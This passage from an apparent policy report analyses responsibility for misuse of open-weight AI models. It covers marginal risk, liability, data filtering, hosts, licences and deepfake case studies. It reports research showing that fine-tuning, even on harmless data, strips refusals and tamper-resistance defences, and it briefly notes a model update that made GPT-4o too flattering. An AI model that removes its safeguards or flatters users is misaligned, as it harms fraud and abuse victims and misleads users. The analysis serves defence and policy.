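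The conclusion is right, but the example doesn't count against marginal risk. With one careless laboratory, the monthly chance of a pandemic is 1%. With two it is 1.99%, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, and the marginal measure barely excuses it. The moral objection only conflicts with the measure when the harms overlap, as they do when fraudsters would switch to another model. Even then, it is an objection to using marginal risk to measure blame, since two campers who each walk away from a burning campfire are both careless, whatever the other did.

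Critics also say that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation. A company that calculates its own marginal risk treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, even though others might hold back if it did. In the invented example, the first developer would conclude that restraint saves 10 units and the rival that restraint saves nothing, so neither would propose an agreement that could save 90. The critics are right that this is a gap in the method, because each company's calculation is correct but leaves out an option that would do far more good.

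### Why the difference still matters

A decision still has to be judged by what it changes. As in Brander and colleagues' example of the trawled fish, withholding a model achieves little if somebody else supplies one instead. It also deprives everyone who would have used the model for something harmless. A developer that looked only at the 100 units of harm done with its own model would greatly overestimate how much harm it could prevent by withholding it.

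Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, applies this reasoning to government restrictions. He argues that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels or to providers in other countries, where oversight is weaker. His evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions on chips and office software, but not how many fraudsters would find an equally good model if a developer withheld one. Whether restraint saves 10 units or 80 depends on that number.

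Others use the baseline to argue for more openness. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence of unacceptable risk, and that there was little evidence of a material increase in catastrophic risk over the baseline. It points out that other defences, such as banks blocking suspicious payments, work whether or not a model refuses.

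This standard is hard to meet because much of the evidence arrives too late. As NTIA notes, researchers mostly study models that are already public, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release, when nobody can recall it. Testing deliberately modified versions before release, as OpenAI has done, provides some of this evidence earlier. The commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release. Its judgement about the baseline dates from August 2025 and needs checking against newer models, because in April 2026 two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that British government testers had recorded.

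Some developers argue instead that their taking part improves the outcome. If the first company to build a very powerful system determines what happens, a careful company that overtakes a careless one reduces the risk. Publishing a safer open-weight model offers less of this benefit, because the careless company's model remains available and fraudsters can choose whichever suits them. The safer model would help only if it led the other developer to publish something better or not to publish at all.

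### The first release at a new level

Suppose four developers publish equally capable models three months apart, and someone strips the safeguards from each one immediately. Expected annual harm rises by 90 units when the first model appears and stays at that level.

Compared with what was already available when each model was released, the first model adds 90 units of harm a year and the other three add none. If only the first developer had not released its model, the same harm would have begun three months later with the second model's release. The first developer's decision therefore caused a quarter of a year's harm, or 22.5 units, while the later developers' decisions still caused none.

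Both comparisons assign most of the marginal risk to whoever releases first, but they differ on how large that risk is. NTIA's third condition uses the first comparison, because it counts only weights that are already public. A consequential forecast uses the second, because it includes what would have happened next. The second is more accurate if the prediction is sound, but predicting that a rival is about to publish is convenient for a developer, and outsiders can't easily check the prediction. Two companies could each use such a prediction about the other to justify releasing first.

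Closed models can have a head start of only a few months over open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index of ability and looks back to the day when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and Amazon had published Ergo's on 1 December.

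On this general measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than any earlier open-weight model. Ergo, released 27 days later, scored below the level open-weight models had already reached, so its marginal risk compared with existing open models should be low. Kimi's marginal risk is harder to estimate. Without Kimi, people who wanted a strong open model would have had Ergo within a month, but Ergo's score was lower by a margin that the best closed models had taken 84 days to gain.

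A general score is a poor guide to any one kind of misuse, though. Because Moonshot had filtered material on cyberattacks out of Kimi's training data, a model with a lower overall score might still be the first to reach its level of hacking ability. An assessor would need to check separately for each kind of harm whether a release was the first at its level.

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In October it estimated the gap in hacking at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private tests. This is possibly because developers train for public tests, deliberately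 or not, in which case public scores would make open models seem closer to the frontier than they are.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, and in the networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had mostly been six to ten months.

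AISI treats this interval as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A developer that publishes weights two months sooner than anyone else would have takes two months of preparation away from every defender. The harm in those two months could well be greater than in two later months, when more organisations have repaired their systems. The figure of 22.5 units for a three-month head start is based on a constant rate of harm, so it may understate the harm the first developer added.

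Preparation time also gives a government a reason to ask for delay even when it has no hope of prevention. If a rival will certainly publish in three months, withholding a model for three months has the same effect on total harm from fraud as withholding it permanently, but burdens harmless users much less.

### Three possible repairs

Regulators could compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023. This is close to what Alaga and Chen call a "pre-AI" baseline. In the example of nine small steps, the first release would score 10 units, the second 20 and the ninth 90, so a limit of 50 would stop the series after five releases. A developer could no longer lower its score by citing a careless competitor's release.

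However, a fixed baseline would give a near-copy of an existing model the same score of 90 as the original, even though withholding the copy would achieve nothing. The baseline also becomes harder to use over time, because banks, email filters and criminals have all changed since 2023, and nobody can observe how much fraud there would be today if AI had stopped improving then. Developers could reasonably report two figures, one against the fixed baseline to show how far the total has moved, and one against current models to show what this release changes.

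Another possibility is a cumulative budget, where regulators decide how much added harm society will accept over a period and each release uses up some of it. Three steps of 10 units would exhaust a budget of 30, and so would thirty steps of 1. The budget would have to cover all developers together, because giving ten companies 30 units each would permit ten times the harm.

A budget creates a new timing problem. The first company to reach a new level uses most of the budget, and companies that follow with similar models use almost none. Developers might then rush to publish before the budget runs out, leaving defenders less time to prepare. If a release proved more harmful than its developer had estimated, the regulator could not get the units back. It would therefore have to hold a large reserve, probably so large that people would argue about its size instead of about individual releases.

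The third repair is to judge all comparable releases together. For the first developer and its rival, an assessor would find that harm would be 90 units lower if both held back. This recovers the 80 units missing from the individual accounts. Dividing them would still require a rule such as the Shapley value, but a regulator who wants to reduce the harm may not need to divide it.

The joint figure is useful to people who can influence every release, by law or by agreement. Agreement is easier when the harm would also fall on the developer. A developer that believed its system had a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff, would have a strong reason to stop even if no one else were building one. It would mainly need assurance that its competitors would stop too. With fraud, strangers such as the pensioner bear the losses, and a company that breaks the agreement may gain customers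 without paying for any of the harm, so the agreement would need some kind of penalty.

No single government can influence every release. An American ban on publishing weights in late 2026 would have stopped Ergo but left Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more capable by Raschka's measure, available for download. If the first developer in the invented example were American and its rival Chinese, a ban in the United States alone would prevent 10 units of harm a year, a ban in China alone would prevent none, and a ban in both countries would prevent 90.

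## Who was able to prevent the misuse, and at what cost?

In the invented example, withholding the base model would prevent 90 units of harm a year, but it would also deprive everyone who uses the model harmlessly. A host might prevent a third as much harm by deleting a few files. Marginal risk measures only the harm, so deciding who should act also requires comparing the burden that prevention would place on each party.

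### The cheapest preventer

A principle from the economics of law, associated with Guido Calabresi and Steven Shavell, is that whoever can reduce expected harm most cheaply should be responsible for preventing it. If a factory can stop a leak with a $100 valve, and its neighbours would otherwise need $10,000 worth of water filters, the factory should have to fit the valve.

In the pensioner's case, the modifier could have prevented the fraud most easily, by leaving the model's refusals in place. But putting the whole burden on modifiers would achieve little. This modifier is known only by a username, and a fraudster needs only one working derivative, so deterring nine modifiers out of ten might prevent almost no fraud. Lawmakers therefore have to consider more burdensome measures by parties they can reach.

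Suppose the host can find and delete derivatives advertised as stripped, at a cost of 2 units a year. That prevents 30 of the 80 units of joint harm, because casual fraudsters give up. The base developer can spend 12 units a year on a more durable safeguard, which halves whatever joint harm is left. (These numbers are invented too, and costs are in the same units as harm.)

| Who acts | Cost per year | Joint harm left |
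|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 80 |
| Host only | 2 | 50 |
| Base developer only | 12 | 40 |
| Both | 14 | 25 |

Both the host and the developer should act. The host prevents each unit of harm at a lower cost, but after it has acted, the developer's safeguard still prevents another 25 units at a cost of 12. A crude version of the principle would miss this and put the whole burden on the host. Withholding the model would prevent the last 25 units, and the 10 that the base model adds by itself, but would cost far too much if the lost harmless uses are worth 200 units.

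Dividing compensation between the parties can leave each with too little reason to act. Suppose the developer has added its safeguard and a court makes the host pay a tenth of the victims' losses. Deleting the files would cost the host 2 units and reduce those losses by 15, but the host would save only 1.5. It would therefore leave the files up, even though deleting them would make society 13 units better off. A duty to take a specific measure avoids this problem if the penalty for ignoring it exceeds the cost of complying. Negligence law can have a similar effect.

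### Responsibility and control

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing software Drupal, argues instead that responsibility for harm should fall on the people who controlled the choices that made it possible. The base developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. The host controls what it displays about a model's origin, how it checks uploaded files and who can download them. A company that builds a product with the model decides which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Several parties can be responsible for the same incident because each had a separate opportunity to prevent it.

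Buytaert compares this to his own project, Drupal. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, and Drupal isn't responsible merely because the site uses its code. But Drupal's security team controls how it handles a reported flaw, so it keeps the report private until a fix is ready and then tells site owners to upgrade. He also notes that in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. A host that distributes a file advertised as having no safeguards is in a somewhat similar position.

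The two principles usually lead to the same conclusion, since nobody can prevent harm through a choice they don't control. They can lead to different conclusions about the release itself, because the developer has complete control over it, but cancelling it would take a great deal away from harmless users. Buytaert would let a government block a release only if publishing would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking would meaningfully reduce the danger. He excludes fraud from "catastrophic", and as of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that threshold, though he thought one eventually would.

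If responsibility depended on who had control on the day of the fraud, a developer could escape it by publishing the weights, because publishing them gives control away. Buytaert's version of the rule avoids this by including earlier choices, and he says that releasing a very dangerous model could be "the last moment anyone had meaningful control". How much misuse the developer could have prevented before release depends on which safeguards survive once other people can change the weights.

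### Refusals are easy to remove

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites work describing safety training as a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. Further training can remove the wrapper and make the abilities usable again. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make the wrapper more durable, but have tested them against different kinds of tampering and with different measures.

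*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same set of tests to 21 open-weight language models, five of which had special defences against tampering. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were more specific and convincing. After tampering, every model could score above 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter.

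They also added seven published defences to three models themselves. None of the defences reliably resisted the full range of tampering while keeping the model useful. The best of the five ready-made defences reduced the worst harm score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the defended model scored about 0.18 for general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the original. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the model also got more questions wrong.

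Some defences worked against a deliberately weakened attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, one defence cut the harm score of one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82. Such a defence might stop an amateur from altering the model, but it would not stop them from downloading a copy whose safeguards an expert has removed.

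Developers' own tests can make such defences look much better than they are. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. In other researchers' tests, the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps.

### Removing knowledge from the training data

The main alternative is to filter the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained one on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others.

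The filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, and a small AI classifier then decides whether to remove it. Most documents never reach the classifier, so the process used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data.

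The filtered models did much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then trained the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after their original training. The questions tested factual knowledge that is harmless by itself, so they don't directly measure whether someone could build a weapon with the model's help.

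This resistance has limits. O'Brien and colleagues tested it with about 17 hours of hostile training on two processors, and a well-funded modifier could afford far more. Giving the model a scientific abstract that contained the answer also got around the filter. Another defence helped with that problem, but nothing they tried withstood hostile training and supplied documents together. They point out that a person who can find the right document may not need much help from the model.

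They also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, which they expected to work even better than leaving the subject out. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology taught the models enough to guess the right answers.

Filtering whole documents out of the training data also removes harmless text, which makes the model less useful to, for example, biologists. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject, and tried to prevent models from learning it without making them worse at biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document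 filtering did.

Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and was ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training. The trend with size is encouraging because the most dangerous models are large, but 1.8 billion parameters is tiny next to a leading model such as Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion.

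Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can produce durable safeguards when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering, but not when they try to remove a simple tendency, such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI's disappointing results with gpt-oss suggest that success can also depend on the details of the filtering. Mistakes are expensive because a developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run.

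Filtering training data is the most durable safeguard available, but it does little against fraud, the easiest misuse to predict. Scam messages are ordinary persuasive writing, which a developer can't remove from the data without ruining the model for everyone.

For image models, filtering is more promising. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a 2024 workshop held with GitHub, recommends that developers remove child sexual abuse material from their training data and report it. It also recommends keeping images of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model is less likely to learn to combine the two.

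### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking falls somewhere between biology and fraud, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer was able to remove from a leading open-weight model. Constantin reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, which measures how often a model can exploit real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
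| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing cyberattack material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57 percentage points, and the removal cancelled only about a sixth of that rise.

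The cuts look more effective when the baseline is other open models. The released version scored almost 5 points below DeepSeek's model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten by almost 5 points. Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do, and on this test it met that aim. The cuts would look much less effective to a regulator who used Kimi K3 as a fixed baseline.

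The filter seems to have reduced the model's useful ability only modestly. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of AI coding agents, just behind the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, though Moonshot's unfiltered version might have scored higher. Another reason the filter removed so little hacking ability may be that a model that understands software well enough to repair it can probably find some ways to break it.

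Even so, reducing ability matters more for this family of models than adding refusals would. According to TechInformed, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. The public versions of the closed American models they compared it with have extra safeguards that run outside the model. A developer can supply such safeguards with an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model privately can leave them out.

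### Modifiers who do damage by accident

Someone who modifies a model to remove its refusals won't test whether it still refuses. A clinic that fine-tunes a model to summarise patient notes would probably be willing to run that test if it knew that fine-tuning could accidentally weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that such accidental damage was less severe than the damage from training on harmful data.

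Newer experiments show that fine-tuning on even a little harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models that fulfilled none of the harmful requests in a standard test, but more than half after fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples. This happened even when the researchers chose examples that conflicted as little as possible with the models' safety training, although that choice reduced the damage.

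The clinic might easily miss the change if it checks only whether the new model does its job well. *SPQR* (2025) measured how harmless fine-tuning affected models' safety, output quality and ability to follow prompts. In many cases, quality and prompt-following stayed the same or improved while harmful behaviour returned.

Testing refusals again after fine-tuning would reveal the problem, and it should take the clinic little work to send the model a set of harmful requests and count how many it fulfils. But someone has to write the requests and decide what counts as a pass, and it would be wasteful for thousands of modifiers to do this separately. It would probably take the least work overall for the base developer to write the test once and publish it with the model, and for each modifier to run it. Partnership on AI recommends that developers provide guidance and safety tools to people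 who build on their models, and mentions a filtering model that Meta released for this purpose.

The base developer can also prevent some accidents directly. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, harmless fine-tuning did not restore the biological knowledge missing from the filtered models, but it quickly undid a defence that the researchers had added after training. A clinic that fine-tuned a filtered model could weaken the model's refusals and make it more willing to write scams, without making it more knowledgeable about biological weapons.

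Many modifiers are hobbyists with little support. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 Americans, including a hair designer and a physiotherapist, who make and share derivatives of image models. They generally supported rules against explicit harm, but had no clear way to check whether their own models were safe. They were unsure how responsibility should be divided between themselves and the developers of the original models. They relied on their own judgment and audience feedback, and the norms of their online communities influenced them more than the platforms' official policies did.

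The study suggests that a duty to test would fail without a usable test, and that well-meaning modifiers might hear about such a test from their online communities sooner than from a platform's terms of service. But nineteen interviewees can't represent everyone who makes derivatives, and someone with criminal plans would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview.

Some modifiers need to do much more than check refusals. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's coding and agentic work entirely by fine-tuning the previous model. The company released the model in stages because it had also become better at hacking. Z.ai was modifying its own model, but another company with similar resources could do the same to somebody else's. The original developer's tests would then be of little use for judging the modified model, and only the modifier could test it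 before release.

### What hosts can do

Unlike a base developer, a host can act after a derivative appears and can act on one file without affecting the rest. It can remove the file, hide it from search results, attach a warning or require people to identify themselves before downloading it. Removal can hinder safety researchers, who sometimes need models that don't refuse. Restricting access would let them continue their work while making the file less convenient for casual fraudsters to get.

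A host can cheaply search for models whose labels advertise missing safeguards, but finding unlabelled ones requires running the models. Even at a dollar each, testing more than three million models once would cost over $3 million, and new models arrive every day. Casper and colleagues note that platforms already struggle to identify models that violate their policies, and say that testing how models respond to tampering would be especially expensive. A host could reasonably search every label but test only the models that many people download.

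If the host searched for files by label, modifiers would remove the labels. But fraudsters use the same labels to find the files, so removing them would also make the files harder for fraudsters to find. The policy would therefore prevent some harm even when modifiers evaded it, although they could still share links privately.

Hosts gain much more control if they also run models for their users. Partnership on AI points out that they can then monitor use, much as an application developer can. Such a host can see that somebody has asked a model for 500 messages to pensioners. That is a reason to expect more from it than from a host that only stores the same file and learns only that somebody has downloaded it.

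### Deployers, users and outsiders

A deployer can prevent some harm that no one earlier in the chain could, because it decides what the model can do in practice. In Buytaert's example, a coding agent writes a command to change a database. Whether the command runs depends on the agent's permissions, which people set. A company can require human approval, keep logs and make changes reversible, whichever model it uses.

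These measures don't help when the deployer is the criminal. A fraudster who runs a model at home with its safeguards removed controls its permissions and is unlikely to report himself. In that case, the party that can most easily prevent the harm may be outside the chain altogether, such as a bank that delays an unusual transfer and phones the pensioner. For sexualised images made without consent, Partnership on AI suggests that social media platforms can limit how far they spread, which reduces the harm after the image has been made.

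### What model cards, use policies and licences can bind

Developers also use documents to try to influence what strangers do with their models. A model card describes a model, a use policy lists what people may and may not do with it, and a licence sets the legal conditions for using and sharing it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

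| What the model had | Share of 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| A use policy | 21.2% |

Developers can use a model card to tell modifiers what to watch for, though the card can't oblige them to act. Many developers did this badly, often giving a general warning that the model might produce harmful content without explaining how they had tested it or when its safeguards failed. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones, so user demand doesn't seem to push developers to improve their cards.

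Use policies are often hard to enforce because users may never have agreed to them. Chae and colleagues explain that American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless users had proper notice of them. Alibaba has a use policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but neither the model cards nor the licences mention it, so a user could read every document that comes with the model without learning that the policy exists.

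Permissive licences create a further problem. About 61% of the models had one, most often Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use, modify and share a work. Apache 2.0's conditions for passing the work on don't include a ban on fraud, and the list of conditions is complete. Chae and colleagues argue that a developer who adds a separate use policy is trying to restrict rights the licence has already granted. Some developers, including Meta, avoid this by putting the restrictions in the licence itself.

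Even then, the licence may not be enforceable. Open-source licences depend on copyright, which usually requires a human author. No court has settled whether copyright covers model weights, which a computer calculates during training, and Chae and colleagues think it probably doesn't. The developer would also have to discover the violation and identify the person responsible, which is difficult when the model runs on a private computer.

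Licence terms can disappear when modifiers replace the parent model's licence with a looser one, as Laufer and colleagues found. Merging models can create conflicting terms. Some open-source licences, such as the GPL, forbid extra restrictions on derivatives, so a model that merges one under such a licence with one whose licence bans certain uses can't comply with both. With distillation, it is unclear whether any terms carry over, because lawyers disagree about how far a licence applies beyond the weights, and model cards rarely disclose which other models supplied the training examples.

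Licence terms would not stop a fraudster, who is already committing a more serious offence than breaking a licence. They matter more to companies with a reputation to protect. They can also give a host clear grounds for removing a file, but only if the host knows which base model the file came from.

### Tracing a derivative to its ancestor

The simplest lineage record is a line in the model card that names the parent model. Adding it takes the modifier almost no effort, and it lets a host find every declared descendant of a model. If researchers discovered that a base model lost its safeguards unusually easily, the host could warn the people who had built on it, much as Drupal's security team warns site owners. But a modifier can omit the line or deliberately name the wrong parent.

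Researchers are developing tests of a model's origin that don't depend on honest disclosure. Casper and colleagues describe three main approaches. A developer can put a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights before release. Other methods compare the weights of two models to estimate whether one descends from the other, and some have reconstructed whole family trees of models. A developer or modifier can create a cryptographic record proving how it trained a model, though someone hiding a model's origin would have no reason to provide one.

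Users can switch off a watermark that depends on special software to generate the output. A watermark built into the weights is more durable, but developers still struggle to make one that is both hard to notice and hard to remove. Comparing weights should work best after light fine-tuning, which leaves most of the parent model intact. It can fail after heavy changes, as Ritch's test did with the pruned and distilled Llama model. A high score on Ritch's scale therefore doesn't prove that two models are unrelated, although a low score is good evidence that they are related.

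All the weight-based tests also require the model file. In the pensioner's case, the police would probably have only the messages, and Partnership on AI reported in 2024 that there was no robust way to mark text so that it could be traced to a model. If the police seized the fraudster's computer, they could compare the model on it with known base models and perhaps with derivatives on a hosting site. A match with a derivative might lead them to the account that uploaded it, but they would still have to identify the account's owner.

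### Which steps can be undone

When OpenAI discovered in 2025 that an update had made its closed GPT-4o model too flattering, it went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled. A developer can fix a mistake before publication by delaying release or training the model again, but it cannot undo the decision to publish. That is a reason to expect more care from the base developer before release than its share of the eventual harm would suggest, and to rely on hosts and deployers for problems that appear later.

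| Who | When | What they can do | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Before and during training | Filter dangerous material from the data | Partly: a modifier can try to teach the missing knowledge |
| Base developer | Before release | Test modified versions, offer limited access, delay publication | Yes, until the weights are public |
| Base developer | At release | Publish the weights, with a test kit and a licence | No, though it can publish a better version |
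| Modifier | After each change | Test refusals and new abilities, name the parent model | Yes before sharing; afterwards only copies the modifier controls |
| Host | At upload and later | Label, restrict or remove a file | Yes: it can restore a file removed by mistake, but can't recall downloads |
| Deployer | Before and during use | Limit tools and data, require approval, keep logs | Usually: it can change the settings or switch the system off |
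| User | During use | Refrain from misuse | Rarely, once a victim has lost money or an image has spread |
| Banks and social media platforms | When the harm is under way | Delay payments, limit the spread of images | Yes: they can release a payment or restore a post |

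## What do documented cases show?

In three documented cases, people adapted image models to make sexual pictures of real women and children, removed language models' refusals, and trained a chatbot on posts from an extremist message board. All three cases began with open-weight base models, but the people who modified them contributed very different amounts to the result.

The cases also rest on different kinds of evidence. A model file on a hosting site shows only that people could use the model. Laboratory tests show what the model can do, and request logs show what people have tried to do with it. Proving misuse requires further evidence, such as an abusive image found in circulation or an attack traced to a model.

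### Sexual images of real people

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Users soon began sharing adapters, which can teach the model what a particular person looks like. Making an adapter takes a few photographs and a good home computer.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found that by the end of 2024, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, held 34,439 models whose makers had tagged them as depicting a celebrity. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times, and four fifths of them were adapters. Not all of the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of 2,083 models of identifiable people on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

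Not all of these files were for sexual images. About 15% of the celebrity models carried the tag "sexy", and 0.2% carried the tag "nude". But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid the more explicit word. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their figures measure how available the models were and not how many images people made with them, which could range from none to thousands per download.

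There is better evidence of what people try to do. *Unmoderated by Design*, a July 2026 audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, monitored requests to image-editing tools that run on Hugging Face's own service. It found that 73% of requests were sexual and that 83% of those, or about three in five of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. It also reported that 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3% of the audited tools showed any sign of checking the images they produced. In a further test from the same audit, described in Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, seven of nine leading image-editing models complied with a request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture.

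*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied 4chan, an anonymous message board where users request, make and exchange fake nude pictures of real people. It found that open-source tools helped widen the range of targets from celebrities to include ordinary people. Hawkins and colleagues also cite a survey in which 13% of British teenagers had some experience of sexual deepfakes, though it doesn't show which models produced the images.

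Hawkins and colleagues could not measure child sexual abuse images, which people usually share in more restricted places. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, reported in October 2023 that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material, so the forum images are evidence of large-scale misuse of derivatives.

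### Who contributed what to the images

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, it could have guessed that people would make fake nudes, because they had already done so with photo-editing software. It had less reason to expect a large public collection of adapters for particular people. Black Forest Labs had much more reason to expect one when it released Flux, a rival open-weight model, in August 2024. By then people had been uploading celebrity models to Civitai for 21 months. An assessment of Flux's foreseeable modifications therefore had to include sexual deepfakes, even if there was some doubt about whether Stable Diffusion's did. Later developers have to do more under the same boundary rule because they can see what happened to earlier models.

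Calculating shares is harder. The base model contributes the ability to make realistic pictures, and the adapter contributes a particular person's likeness. A convincing picture of that person requires both, so the Shapley value divides the harm equally between the base developer and the modifier. A measure based on likeness would assign nearly all the harm to the modifier, while one based on realism would assign most of it to the base developer.

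A second modifier can complicate the division of responsibility. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was hosting more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. The adapters were for a model already used mainly for pornography. If someone had made that model from a general-purpose one, the images would depend on the base developer, the modifier who specialised the model in pornography and the modifier who added the victim's face. The Shapley value would then assign each of them a third of the responsibility. Treating the two modifiers as one party would raise the base developer's share to a half.

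An adapter's marginal risk depends on who it could harm. Two language models without refusals can write much the same scam message, but an adapter trained on one woman's face is useless for making pictures of another. Removing it could make a real difference to her, especially if she isn't famous and nobody else is likely to make a replacement, while removing one of a film star's many adapters would do less. Targeting a private individual therefore often adds more risk than uploading another copy of a language model stripped of its refusals.

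Base models are easier to replace, but the arrival of Flux seems to have mattered even though Stable Diffusion was already available. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in the month Flux was released. Hawkins and colleagues found that, among derivatives with either base model's name in their titles, 29% of those based on Flux depicted identifiable people, compared with 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion. They attribute the growth to better image quality and cheaper fine-tuning. Some makers presumably switched from Stable Diffusion to Flux, so Flux probably increased harm by less than one would infer from the number of Flux adapters.

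Hosts had the best opportunity to limit the spread of these files. Civitai told Thorn, a child-protection non-profit, that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child sexual abuse material and was removing roughly five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic pictures of children. Civitai's rules on depicting adults restricted the example pictures beside a model more clearly than the model itself, so an uploader could advertise an adapter with a non-sexual portrait and let users make sexual images on their own computers.

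A small group of uploaders supplied most of the files. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded celebrity models to Civitai, almost half had uploaded only one. The rest had uploaded 96% of the total, and one person had uploaded 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning prolific uploaders. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), Civitai announced in May 2025 that it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people.

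Hugging Face had stricter rules, which already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents, but it did not enforce them consistently. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July 2025 that the company had removed only some of the models journalists had sent it and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. The adapters of political figures turned up on the same platform eleven months later.

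Hawkins and colleagues think base developers could filter more sexual material from their training data, but they expect limited benefits because fine-tuning is so easy. A modifier can add the filtered material back along with the victim's face. This foreseeable harm therefore falls within the base developer's area of responsibility, but the developer can probably only reduce it, not prevent it. A host can delete the adapters one by one.

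### Language models without refusals

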